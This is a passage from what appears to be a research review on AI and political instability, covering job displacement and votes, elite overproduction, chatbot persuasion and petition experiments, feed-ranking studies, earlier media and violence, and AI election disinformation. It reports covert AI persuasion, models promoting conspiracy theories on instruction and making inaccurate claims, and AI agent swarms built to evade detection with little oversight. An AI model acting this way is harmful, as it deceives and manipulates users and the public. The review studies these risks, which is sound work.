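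However, the statements increased polarisation among people who were neither working nor studying, people over 65, and people whose jobs are highly exposed to AI. If AI puts more people in the first group, the moderate average of 2024 may be a poor guide to opinion later in the decade.

Neither set of experiments can show how long such changes last or how much they matter. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. In between, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have overshadowed the few paragraphs about robots that participants had read. Some 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3 per cent did. Reading about job losses is also much milder than a year of failed job applications, and it might produce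 different politics. The experiments measure the effect of a message, while the natural experiments on imports and robots measured the effect of the losses themselves.

Lower trust combined with less willingness to take part looks more like withdrawal than factionalism, a predictor of instability that, in Marshall and Cole's sense, requires rival camps that recruit and confront each other. Withdrawal might matter more for democratic erosion, because an elected leader who attacks the courts has less to fear from citizens who have stopped caring about the courts.

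### Local AI hiring and votes

In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared votes across American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. For each occupation in a county, they calculated how much the share of job advertisements mentioning AI skills had risen, then weighted these increases by the occupation's share of the county's jobs around 2009. The Democratic vote share rose by an extra 3.4 percentage points in counties where this measure was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 5 points in Republican-leaning counties and about 2 in Democratic strongholds.

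They offer two explanations. AI hiring improved the local economy, and moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House, which was then the Democrats. AI hiring also attracted graduates, who lean Democratic wherever they live. Robots and Chinese imports had pushed voters to the right by destroying jobs, whereas this study measures new jobs.

One standard deviation is about one extra AI job in every thousand advertised, which seems too small a change to move more than three voters in a hundred. The effect may arise partly because AI hiring was higher in places that were becoming more educated and more Democratic anyway. Studies of this type usually multiply national changes by local job patterns, so that local conditions cannot influence the measured shock. The formula here uses each county's own advertisements, so local conditions could influence it. Antoniades and colleagues did control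 for robots, imports and the pandemic, and they used the period between 2016 and 2020, before AI spread widely, as a check.

Researchers can use the November 2026 midterm elections to distinguish between the two explanations, because the president is now a Republican. If voters reward the party in power for local AI hiring, Republicans should have done relatively well in counties with more of it. If AI hiring mainly brings in graduates, Democrats should have kept their advantage there. The test would be imperfect because fewer moderates vote in midterms, which is one reason Antoniades and colleagues studied only presidential races. It would also reveal little about displaced workers. To study them, researchers would need a local measure of lost entry-level jobs.

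### Elite overproduction

If AI mainly closes off office careers, it may create a group of educated people with frustrated expectations, whom some theorists consider more dangerous than the poor. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues that societies become unstable when they produce more people who expect high positions than there are positions to fill. He calls this elite overproduction. In his account, some of those who miss out become a counter-elite, with the education and contacts to organise other people's discontent.

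His structural-demographic theory extends an argument that Jack Goldstone, later the lead author of the Task Force model, made in 1991 about revolutions in the early modern world. Goldstone argued that population growth had lowered wages, crowded the upper classes and bankrupted governments. Turchin turned the three pressures into an index of political stress:

stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

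In its basic form, the first term rises when ordinary wages fall relative to GDP per head, more people live in cities, or more people are in their twenties. The second rises when elites become more numerous relative to government posts or their incomes fall relative to GDP per head. The third is government debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the level of distrust in the state.

In Treisman's model, growth lowers the estimated risk whoever receives it, but its effect on Turchin's index depends on whether wages and elite incomes keep up. If AI raised GDP per head by 10 per cent while wages, elite incomes and government debt stayed the same, the first two terms of the index would each rise by 10 per cent and the debt ratio would fall by 9 per cent. The index would therefore rise by 10 per cent (1.1 × 1.1 ÷ 1.1). If wages and elite incomes grew in step with GDP instead, the index would fall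 by 9 per cent.

In his best-known forecast, a 2010 letter in *Nature*, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He noted that political violence in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and pointed to stagnant wages, surplus graduates and rising public debt. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against a long-running archive of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had risen steeply in the United States, the United Kingdom and the other western European countries they examined. In January 2021, rioters stormed the US Capitol.

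This is a better record than most political forecasters have, but it is one success in one decade, across countries that influence one another. The prediction included no probability and no threshold for failure. Protest also increased in many other parts of the world during the 2010s, including in countries with quite different wages, elites and debts. The archive draws largely on newspaper reports, so greater press interest in protest would raise its counts. Many historians also distrust general laws based on patchy data from distant centuries, and three peaks are thin evidence for a cycle. Nobody has shown how much a given rise in the index adds to the yearly chance of civil war or democratic breakdown.

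Cross-national statistics give Turchin's theory little support. The share of young people did not improve Goldstone and colleagues' forecasts, and in Collier and Hoeffler's data more schooling was associated with less war. However, neither study measured the factor Turchin emphasizes most, the number of educated people relative to the positions they expect.

Applying the theory to AI also requires changing the index, which counts government posts and so would miss a law firm or bank that stopped recruiting trainees. The young people in the payroll data include customer-service staff and software developers, few of whom would have joined an elite anyway. According to Meng and Chen, one recent comparison found weaker employment among young Americans both with and without degrees, which suggests a bad job market for young people in general more than a surplus of graduates.

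Under the theory, if too many graduates are competing for too few careers, the political risk is the same whether firms stopped hiring because of AI or because they had over-hired in 2021. AI matters if it makes the shortage permanent, since a graduate who finds a good job at 30 has less reason to turn against the system than one who never does. To test this, researchers would have to spend years following graduates shut out of AI-exposed occupations and recording whether they became activists, donors or candidates for movements hostile to the existing order. The payroll records contain no information about politics, and the attitude experiments lasted only minutes.

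## Controlled experiments on AI, persuasion and polarisation

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in a few minutes, and by more than campaign advertising usually does. It is much less clear whether they can create the factional politics that precede civil wars and regime changes. Factionalism means rival camps rather than strong opinions, so experiments are more relevant to it when they measure hostility between parties or willingness to act for one side. Most chatbot experiments instead measure opinion on a single question.

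### Persuasion on policy issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Opinion shifted by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

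The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would persuade a person most. Using it raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Small parties and foreign governments could therefore afford persuasive chatbots, and the big AI companies' safeguards would not stop them.

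The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking showed that 16 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the average conversation, compared with 30 per cent in the most persuasive set-ups, which moved opinion by 15.9 points. But false claims do not seem to make models more persuasive, since a model told to invent evidence made more of them and was no more persuasive. The likelier explanation for the inaccuracy is that models make more mistakes when they produce many claims quickly.

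Conversation may matter less than these figures imply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chats were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly better than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves more weight because their sample was far larger.

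### Persuasion about candidates

Opinions of presidential candidates were harder to change, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted with a bot that argued for one of them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

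The Canadian and Polish experiments, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, produced shifts of up to 10 points, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. American voters may have shifted less because they already knew both candidates well. In all three countries, bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, although all the bots had instructions to stick to the facts.

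The bots changed the minds of a candidate's opponents more than they strengthened the views of supporters. If both parties used such bots and reached each other's voters, the two camps would move closer together, which is the opposite of factionalism. If people talked only to bots on their own side, the divide would widen, but that effect was slight in these experiments.

Voters in a polarised country might also refuse to listen to a bot they associate with the other side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people given the stronger prompt to see the chatbot as biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. So chatbots might become less able to persuade opponents as a country's politics become more hostile.

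### Getting supporters to act

Political blocs need people who will act for their side, and AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with people who chatted about a neutral topic.

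The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Supplying information changed opinions most but increased signatures least, although it still raised signing by 16 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not.

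These results are more relevant to factionalism than changes of opinion are, because a movement grows when sympathisers start to act. A party could use chatbots to make its own side more active without making anyone's views more extreme. But signing a petition is easy and safe, and the petitions were for ordinary causes that do not divide a country into two camps. The experiments do not show whether a chatbot could get people to attend a weekly meeting or join a militia.

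### Paid conversations and everyday use

Nearly all of these participants were paid to talk about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these groups had one openly persuasive chat on the subject at the end.

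The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open chat moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1 per cent of votes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open chat would have changed 21 per cent.

The assistant had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who did encounter it were not much more persuaded. The estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open chat, probably because a passing mention persuades much less than a sustained argument. The group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less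 willing to keep using it.

A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues, who only changed the assistant's instructions and kept those restrained. It could train a model to persuade, or have it favour one party on many subjects. However, they chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and party loyalty should be harder to shift.

The open chats would matter if many voters sought them out. If one voter in ten had such a conversation and all the chatbots argued for the same side, a 21-point shift among those voters would move the whole electorate by about 2 points (0.1 × 21). If the effect faded as fast as the effects in the British experiments on policy issues, less than 1 point would remain after a month. A shift of that size could decide a close referendum, but it would not divide a country into hostile blocs. Few people seem to have these conversations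 now. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

### Conspiracy theories

People who believe that the other party secretly controls the state have little reason to compromise with that party, so AI might ease factional politics by weakening such beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, and then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent and was still lower two months later. According to Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, a professional fact-checker checked some of the AI's claims and rated 99.2 per cent of them as true.

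In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same three researchers repeated the experiment with another 2,193 Americans to find out why the chats work. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the first study and 14.6 points in the second, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something else. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the chat as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. It shrank to 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument.

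Other experiments have found that the effect does not depend on people's trust in AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that it persists when people think they are talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots work despite being recognisable as AI. However, most participants in *Just the Facts* still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who had thought it more likely true than false, 17 to 23 per cent came to think it more likely false.

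AI can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for it or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
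| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth company-built model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. Companies can therefore build models that resist this use, but in early 2026 most had not. Republicans and Democrats were about equally easy to persuade.

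Two other findings are more encouraging. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. People were also reluctant to spread what the AI had talked them into. The share who said they would post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after an AI argued for it. However, participants only said what they would post, and none of them had a group of fellow believers who might reward them for posting it.

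### Drafting common ground

AI can also help groups find a position that most of their members accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues put British participants into small groups to discuss contested policy questions. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a group statement, and the model revised the draft after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen in groups that only exchanged opinions.

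In a chapter of Pournaras and colleagues' handbook, Sharoff suggests that AI could also help people who lack the vocabulary of public debate to turn everyday experience into arguments, though with the risk of bias and false information.

Participants in Tessler and colleagues' study had agreed to look for common ground and lost nothing by finding it. Leaders of rival blocs often have more to lose, since a party leader who endorses a compromise may face a challenge from within the party. A well-drafted statement could help leaders who want an agreement but cannot find the words, though it would be of little use where leaders gain from the conflict itself.

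### Social media feeds

Social media platforms use algorithms to decide which posts people see first, and far more people encounter politics this way than in a debate with a chatbot. The first large experiments found little effect on opinion. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the usual algorithmic ranking. In results published in 2023, these users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change.

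Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suggest why in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Some users switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. The table shows the change in each outcome, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their usual feed.

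| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant except the last, which is borderline, and none of those in the second column are. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching it off. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it would have missed any lasting effect of this kind.

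However, switching the algorithm on did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish a slow effect from no effect.

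*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed people's feelings towards the other party. A browser extension sent participants' X feeds to a language model, which flagged posts that combined several signs of partisan hostility, such as contempt for opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

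Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between American parties. The confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warmer group. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long the changes lasted. We also don't know whether a year of such a feed would have a larger effect than a week.

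The two X experiments are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the most hostile posts, about a tenth of an average feed, while Gauthier and colleagues compared the feeds that X actually offered, which differed in many ways besides hostility. Together, the experiments suggest that feeds can affect hostility between parties, but the design of the feed matters more than whether an algorithm ranks it. Removing hostile posts did not significantly reduce people's use of X, so a platform could probably do it at little commercial cost.

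### From individual opinions to rival blocs

Even a lasting rise in voters' hostility would not by itself make a country factional. Goldstone and colleagues attribute the danger to relations among political elites, and leaders can refuse to compromise while most voters remain moderate. Politicians can also keep passing laws together and accepting election defeats for years while voters dislike each other's parties. The experiments leave out the party leaders, donors, broadcasters and organisers who turn opinions into political blocs.

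The experiments also mostly change one opinion at a time. In a factional country, people's views on taxes, religion and foreign policy line up with their camp, so each dispute divides the same groups. Persuading someone on a single issue could weaken that pattern as easily as strengthen it, since a conservative who comes to support a basic income then shares a position with the left. The X algorithm shifted opinions on several subjects in the same direction, which is closer to what happens when blocs form, but it didn't change party loyalty.

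This evidence suggests that AI is most likely to increase factionalism by helping parties organise. X's algorithm led some users to activists, and chatbots got supporters of a cause to sign petitions. If parties used both methods for years, they might build larger and more active followings, and their leaders might then fear their own activists more than the other side. These later effects have no experimental support.

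Another problem is that the experiments described here took place mostly in the United States and Britain, with smaller ones in Canada and Poland. The Task Force model's highest odds ratios are for partial democracies, where parties may represent ethnic groups and losing an election can mean losing jobs, land or protection. Chatbots might persuade fewer people there, because a voter who depends on a party for safety has little reason to weigh arguments for or against it. But a false rumour of an attack might have much worse consequences there than in the United States.

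Researchers could close part of the gap by experimenting on politicians instead of voters. They could offer AI campaign tools to a random half of the candidates in local elections, then compare how often the winners in each group attacked opponents, voted with opponents or refused to accept an election result. They could also follow ordinary users through a full electoral cycle and measure whether their opinions moved closer to their party's. If a platform introduced a new feed in some regions before others, researchers could compare how parties behaved in each region, although national politics would make any difference harder to detect.

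The last step, from hostile parties to a factional country, would take the longest to test. By Marshall and Cole's count, fewer than two countries a year became factional for the first time, so a worldwide comparison of countries with more and less political use of AI would need decades of data. A collapse in cooperation between parties would be visible much sooner, because legislatures vote hundreds of times a year.

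## Earlier media, recent elections and political violence

Radio, mobile phones and social media each reached some places before others, so researchers can compare those places to estimate how a new medium affects violence, trust and votes. Such comparisons are difficult for generative AI because it became available across most of the world within months, and the evidence on it consists mostly of fakes that people noticed. Earlier media therefore provide the best evidence of how a change in communication affects real violence.

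### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, nearly all from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which members of the extremist Hutu Power movement had set up the year before, urged Hutu listeners to take part. Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) estimated how many took part because of the broadcasts.

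The radio station RTLM had only two transmitters, and Rwanda's hills could block its signal to one village while a neighbouring village received it clearly. Yanagizawa-Drott used terrain maps to calculate reception in 1,065 villages. He compared villages within the same commune (a local district), adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on which hills blocked the signal. To measure participation, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and more than 430,000 for attacks as individuals.

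When a village's RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13 per cent more people took part in the violence. Across Rwanda, the station accounted for about 51,000 participants, or 10 per cent of the total. A station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, so the content mattered, not just the radio signal. RTLM seemed to have the most influence in villages where few people could read and Tutsis were a small minority.

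Militia violence also increased in villages near those with reception. This indirect effect added about 16,000 militia participants, while the direct effect added about 6,000. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited face to face in neighbouring villages.

The estimate is based on where people could hear RTLM, because nobody recorded who listened. Only about a third of households owned a radio. Besides persuading people, the broadcasts made it clear that the government would not punish killing or looting, and that Hutus who refused to take part would be treated as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was real, since militias and the army killed thousands of moderate Hutus. An anonymous social media account can spread hatred, but people have little reason to believe its promises and threats unless those in power back them.

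### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Mobile phones let people communicate without a broadcaster, which can help rebels recruit and plan. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared those with and without mobile coverage. In a typical square without coverage, the chance of organised violence in 2008 was about 1 per cent. Coverage raised it by about half a percentage point in their simpler models and by one to three points in models comparing squares within the same country.

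The study controlled for population, income, terrain and earlier fighting, because phone companies build first where people and money are. After the study also controlled for fighting in neighbouring squares, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the simpler models but stayed strong in the comparisons within countries.

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite in Iraq, where attacks fell after phone coverage expanded. They combined the opening dates of 2,416 phone towers with military records of about 169,000 attacks on American, allied and Iraqi government forces between 2004 and 2009. When a district gained about two more towers than usual in a month, attacks the following month were about 10 per cent lower. Near towers that brought coverage to a new area, attacks fell by about 40 per cent of their average level. Towers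 that only added capacity where coverage already existed made no clear difference, so a general decline in the war cannot explain the result.

Shapiro and Weidmann attribute the fall mainly to civilians, who could report insurgents by phone with less risk of being seen by a neighbour. The effect was largest in Sunni areas, where meeting an informant had been most dangerous. Roadside bomb attacks also declined, even though insurgents could use phones to detonate the bombs.

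The two studies may disagree partly because of their data. Pierskalla and Hollenbach's records of violence came largely from the news media, which are more likely to hear about an attack where people have phones. Shapiro and Weidmann calculate that this bias would have to be very large to explain the whole African result, but they think the true effect is probably much smaller than the estimate. The results may also differ because American and Iraqi forces could act on a tip within hours or days, while many African governments had few means of doing so.

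In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel attribute the contrast to two competing effects of phones, which help rebels coordinate but also help people who support the government. They note that insurgents in Afghanistan and India targeted phone networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that maintained them badly. If phones reduced insurgent attacks in Iraq, the insurgents there misjudged their interests. An armed group's enthusiasm for AI would likewise be weak evidence that AI was helping it.

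### Mobile internet, trust and votes

Third-generation (3G) networks made it practical to browse the web and watch videos on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, matched the spread of these networks with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. In the average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access over the decade, and this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51 per cent.

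They mainly compared regions of the same country that received 3G at different times. As a check, they used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows network construction, and got similar results. Access to 3G did not change people's satisfaction with life or their confidence in the local police, whom people could judge without the internet.

Confidence in government fell only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government controlled newspapers and television. It rose in the few least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland. Real corruption scandals also changed opinion more in regions with 3G. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from citizens learning true things about their governments, although Guriev and colleagues had no data to test how much false stories contributed.

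In Europe, the spread of 3G mobile internet reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in the average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Accurate information about bad government can therefore help leaders who go on to weaken courts and elections, though it can also help voters remove corrupt leaders. Chatbots that answer questions about politicians could have either effect.

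### Facebook and attacks on refugees

About a million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and some opponents of their arrival responded with arson, assaults and vandalism. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents across 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. It used weekly counts of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), and estimates of how many people in each municipality used the page.

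In weeks with many AfD posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in places with more Facebook users. Those places might have had more people hostile to refugees, so Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when Facebook failed nationwide or the internet failed locally. During the failures, the extra attacks in places with many users disappeared. The pattern also held when they measured Facebook use by how many local people used Nutella's Facebook page, which is not political. AfD posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

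Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread existing hatred and pushed some people to act on it. Their 2020 revision adds that right-wing posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports. Attacks remained rare, with fewer than one per hundred municipalities in an average week, and Germany was nowhere near civil war. The study is evidence about scattered violence by individuals, which can occur in a stable democracy.

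### When a new medium led to violence

In Rwanda and Germany, access to a medium led to violence only in combination with hatred that somebody was already directing at a particular group. Messages without that hatred had no measurable effect. In Rwanda the state also approved of the killing. In Iraq, a new medium reduced violence because capable forces opposed the insurgents and civilians could safely help those forces.

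The effect of new media also depends on existing strain. Guriev and colleagues cite Manacorda and Tesei, who found that older mobile networks in Africa made protests more likely during economic downturns. AI could cause economic strain by displacing workers, and could also give protest leaders cheap help with messages and planning. But most protests never become violent, let alone turn into war.

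A message can also cause violence without persuading many people. RTLM worked partly through a few local leaders, and a few thousand incidents were enough to frighten refugees across Germany. Most chatbot experiments measure average opinion, which may barely move while the small minority who might fight become more willing to do so.

These conditions come from comparing studies of different media, countries and kinds of violence, and no study has tested them together. On this evidence, AI propaganda would be most dangerous in a country where a government or armed group already wanted to attack a particular people, had local followers and could protect those followers from punishment. In a rich democracy with working police, an increase in hate crime is more likely than civil war.

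### AI content in elections

Campaigners and foreign governments have used AI-made content in many recent elections. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) lists deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) cites a fake recording of a liberal candidate seeming to discuss vote-rigging, which circulated only days before Slovakia's 2023 election.

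Altman suggests that the recording may have swayed a very close contest, but the winning party finished about five percentage points ahead of the candidate's party, and no study has shown that the recording moved that many voters. He also mentions similar interference in the 2016 Brexit referendum and Chile's 2022 constitutional plebiscite. Both took place before ChatGPT's release, so they are poor evidence about the current generation of AI.

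Romania's Constitutional Court took the strongest action of any official body when it annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, citing undeclared campaign money and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. Intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign in support of Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner of the round. The judges found that the campaign had broken the rules and distorted the contest, but they did not estimate how many votes AI had changed.

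The available counts suggest that AI played a small role in the 2024 elections. Meta reported that during that year's major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. The evidence on older propaganda is also reassuring. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter during the 2016 American election. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study which found that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In the experiment described earlier, an assistant spent eight weeks covertly trying to change its users' views, also with almost no effect.

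Neither argument settles the matter. Counts of fakes miss those that nobody detected, and the best fakes are the hardest to detect. A detected fake may have persuaded nobody, or may have reached most of its audience through the news reports that exposed it. Meta's figure is a share of all misinformation, so it would stay low if AI content grew no faster than the rest. To measure effects, researchers would need something like the German outages, such as a popular chatbot failing suddenly in the weeks before a vote.

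### Coordinated AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while writing in different styles, adjust to people's responses and need little human oversight. Earlier networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm could vary its accounts enough to avoid this kind of detection.

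The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is that a swarm creates a false impression of agreement. Its agents join separate online communities, express the same opinion in each community's language and approve each other's posts. Members see many apparently independent people agreeing and move towards what they take to be the majority view. A swarm could also drive journalists or politicians out of public life through constant abuse, or fill the web with false articles that later AI models learn from. The pro-Russian Pravda network already seems to be trying the last tactic by publishing duplicate articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit.

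The most direct route to democratic breakdown is through elections. If swarms spread doubt about an electoral commission, the courts and official statistics for long enough, a leader might find public support for postponing a vote or rejecting its result. Schroeder and colleagues present all these harms as conditional, and no field study has tested this one. The leader would still need officials, judges or soldiers to go along with the decision.

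Platforms have an incentive to act against fake accounts if users start to leave, and people may turn to private groups or established news outlets. But platforms also benefit when fake accounts raise their activity figures, so they might only keep the problem at a tolerable level. Better detection can also mistake real activists for bots. A government that wanted to discredit a protest movement could then call its members fake.

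### Automated disinformation in Africa

Daniel Schroeder also led *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the countries where such campaigns might do the most harm. The study ranks AI-supported campaigns in four levels and found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale anywhere.

| Level | What the AI does | Role of people |
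|---|---|---|
| Assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Plan and run the campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Supports many accounts with different identities | Direct most of what the accounts do |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets as users respond | Supervise less |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its intermediate aims and divides up tasks | Give little direction |

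They treat the highest level as speculative and expect mixed campaigns to come first, with AI producing and translating large amounts of content and local people contributing trusted accounts, local knowledge and judgement. Such campaigns have already begun. In one state-backed operation, AI use coincided with more articles and no detected loss of credibility among readers. Another report identified a pro-government network on X in Rwanda that used AI.

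Limited internet access reduces the number of people these campaigns reach directly. In 2025 about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio remained the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed in 2024–25. But journalists, officials, politicians and religious leaders are among those online, and radio shows and conversations spread what they post. A rumour passed on this way can lose any sign of its artificial origin. RTLM also influenced people who did not listen to it, through local leaders, so low internet use may offer less protection than it seems.

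AI models perform worse in most African languages than in English. This makes fake local identities easier to spot, but it also weakens the software that platforms use to find hate speech and coordinated accounts. Campaigners can hire local speakers or write in French or English instead, while moderators who depend on software have no equally easy solution.

The study's two main cases, Mali and Ethiopia, have both experienced armed conflict and bitter political divisions. In Mali the army, rebel groups and foreign powers compete online, and about 68 per cent of the media professionals in one survey worried about censorship or censored themselves. The Ethiopian state is better able than Mali's to organise online supporters, and during the war in Tigray people used some hashtags to spread dehumanising language. Neither case study measures whether AI caused violence, but both countries have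 several of the conditions under which earlier media caused it, including an ongoing conflict and groups ready to act on a message.

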